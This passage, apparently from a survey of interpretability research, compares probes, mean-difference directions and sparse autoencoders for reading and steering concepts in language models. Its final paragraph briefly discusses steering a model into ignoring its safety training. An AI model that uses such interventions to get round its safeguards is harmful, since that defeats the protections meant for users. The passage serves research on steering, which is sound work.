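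A smaller example shows how the wrong direction can lead to a false conclusion about a network. If a model computes X1 − X2 and a concept adds the same amount to both numbers, the concept has no effect on the output. But if noise tilts the probe's weights away from (1, 1), a test along those weights will falsely show that the model responds to the concept. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifier weights when the task is only to detect whether a concept is present.

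### Directions between the two extremes

Sadeghi and Becker tested three newer language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Instead of comparing only two directions, they used a whole series:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, rescaled to length 1

Here I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every variance. When λ is near zero, the direction cancels as much noise as the data allow. As λ grows, the direction approaches δ. In the two-number example, the direction is proportional to (1, 2) at λ = 0, (1, 0.26) at λ = 1 and (1, 0.03) at λ = 10.

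They also made the pushes comparable by choosing, for each direction, the strength that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. The concepts were truthfulness, with questions and answers from the TruthfulQA dataset, and sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for reading was. When the researchers repeated the test at ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases. The best probes ranked a random text with the concept above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for δ. But for truthfulness, a direction at or near the best probe had 21 to 64% of the steering effect of δ.

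It is less certain how much worse probes are than δ for steering. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as δ, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56% better. This advantage depended largely on the texts used. The probe used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the start of a concluding sentence. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness in Gemma, matching the texts had the opposite effect. The direction best for reading then steered 30% better than δ, mainly because δ worked much less well without an instruction in the prompt.

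Other work disagrees even about which method reads concepts best. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a 2026 paper on errors by medical language models, cites a 2025 benchmark on Gemma-2 in which the difference of means was the best method for detecting concepts. The paper adds that prompting the model steered it better than any method that changed its activations. The results on reading may differ because noise cancelling depends on the noise behaving the same way in new texts as in the training texts. Sadeghi and Becker tested their probes on held-out texts from the same datasets, which is the most favourable case for noise cancelling.

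A concept can also be easy to read but hard to change in any direction. The same paper on medical models describes research on clinical triage in which a probe detected hazards with a score of 98% on the ranking measure above, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on them. A probe may succeed by picking up information that the network never uses. It may even memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers give words random labels and see whether the probe can learn those too.

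Steering can also succeed when reading fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found this in 10 of 72 combinations of model and task. In those 10, a vector steered the model towards the right answer, but the standard reading method, which applies the model's own final output step to earlier activations, could not find that answer there. A small neural network trained as a probe could read the answer in only 5 of the 10. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore recommends using reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

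### Correlated concepts in sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences require labelled texts. Without labels, researchers can look for concepts by training a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

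*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when concepts are correlated and outnumber a sparse autoencoder's latents, a latent that should represent one concept can also take in part of another. This happens because the mixture lowers the average reconstruction error.

Their simplest model has two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and an autoencoder with a single latent. A is present 25% of the time. B is present in a fifth of those cases and never without A. A latent that points exactly along A reproduces A perfectly and misses B, so its squared error is 1 whenever B occurs and 0.050 on average. The best single direction contains 0.24 units of B for each unit of A. Its error is 0.053 when A occurs alone and 0.553 when both occur, and it averages 0.038 over all inputs. The autoencoder they trained learned nearly this mixture, with about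 a quarter as much B as A.

When concepts A and B were independent, the latent represented A alone. When B was less likely with A present, the latent also included a negative amount of B. Training usually penalises active latents. A strong penalty could prevent this mixing when B was merely more common with A, but it didn't help in the other two correlated cases. An autoencoder with two latents learned both concepts correctly when they were merely correlated.

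Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues used an indirect test. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most in its direction responded to an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets.

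Across autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b with 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents moved much more in the narrow autoencoders, but the measure never reached zero. The trend is better evidence than the nonzero values, because the researchers subtracted only the movement along random directions. Further training may shift latents mainly along directions that are common in the activations, and the new latents probably lie along these.

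Even with more latents, an autoencoder can learn mixtures of correlated concepts if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated 50 correlated concepts, of which 11 were present on average, and allowed the autoencoder only 5 active latents. It learned mixtures with a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true concepts had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher who chose the dictionary with the lower error would therefore reject the correct one. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the latents were most useful for detecting concepts when about 200 were active per token, but many published autoencoders use fewer than 100.

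Mixed latents also cause problems for steering. If a latent for French poetry contains a negative Harry Potter component because the two rarely occur together, steering toward French poetry also steers the model away from Harry Potter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such combinations, which never occurred in training, partly explain why steering with autoencoders often gives disappointing results.

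### What a successful push leaves open

If adding a direction changes the output, the later layers respond to that direction. But adding almost any direction has some effect, so researchers need a comparison. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions. Among wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction.

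Even a specific effect doesn't show which concept the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark also computed a difference of means from text that was not factual, where the last token was either the most likely one or the 100th most likely. As a probe for truth, this direction did worse than chance on some datasets. But when used to steer the 13B model, it had an effect of 0.70 on false statements, nearly as large as that of the direction from the city statements, so someone who saw only the steering result could easily have called it a truth direction. The model may have been responding to probability instead, since true statements about Spanish words are much more probable than false ones (the correlation is 0.95).

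A push can also produce activations that never occur naturally, just as shuffling inputs can produce unrealistic patients. Suppose a network arranged its activations for the twelve months in a circle. A straight push from January to July would pass through the middle, where no month lies. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model's predictions from one distribution of numbers to another and found that a straight path took them far from any distribution of the intended kind, while a curved path through the natural activations kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports the same advantage for curved paths. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses this idea to model why stronger pushes make a model's output worse overall.

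The more serious risk for a causal reading is that an intervention creates an unnatural activation that produces exactly the expected output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) constructs examples in which an intervention switches on a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and the resulting behaviour seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. The intervention does cause the output, but the network ordinarily produces that output in another way.

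Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, with probability 1, no prompt gives a model exactly the same activations as steering does. The proof does not establish that the model's outputs would differ. The possible prompts form a countable set, so they reach only isolated points among all possible activations, and steered activations could differ from the nearest of these by too little to affect the output. In their experiments, though, the closest prompts they found still produced activations far from the steered ones and did not reproduce the steered responses. They conclude that steering a model into ignoring its safety training does not by itself show that a user could do the same with a prompt.
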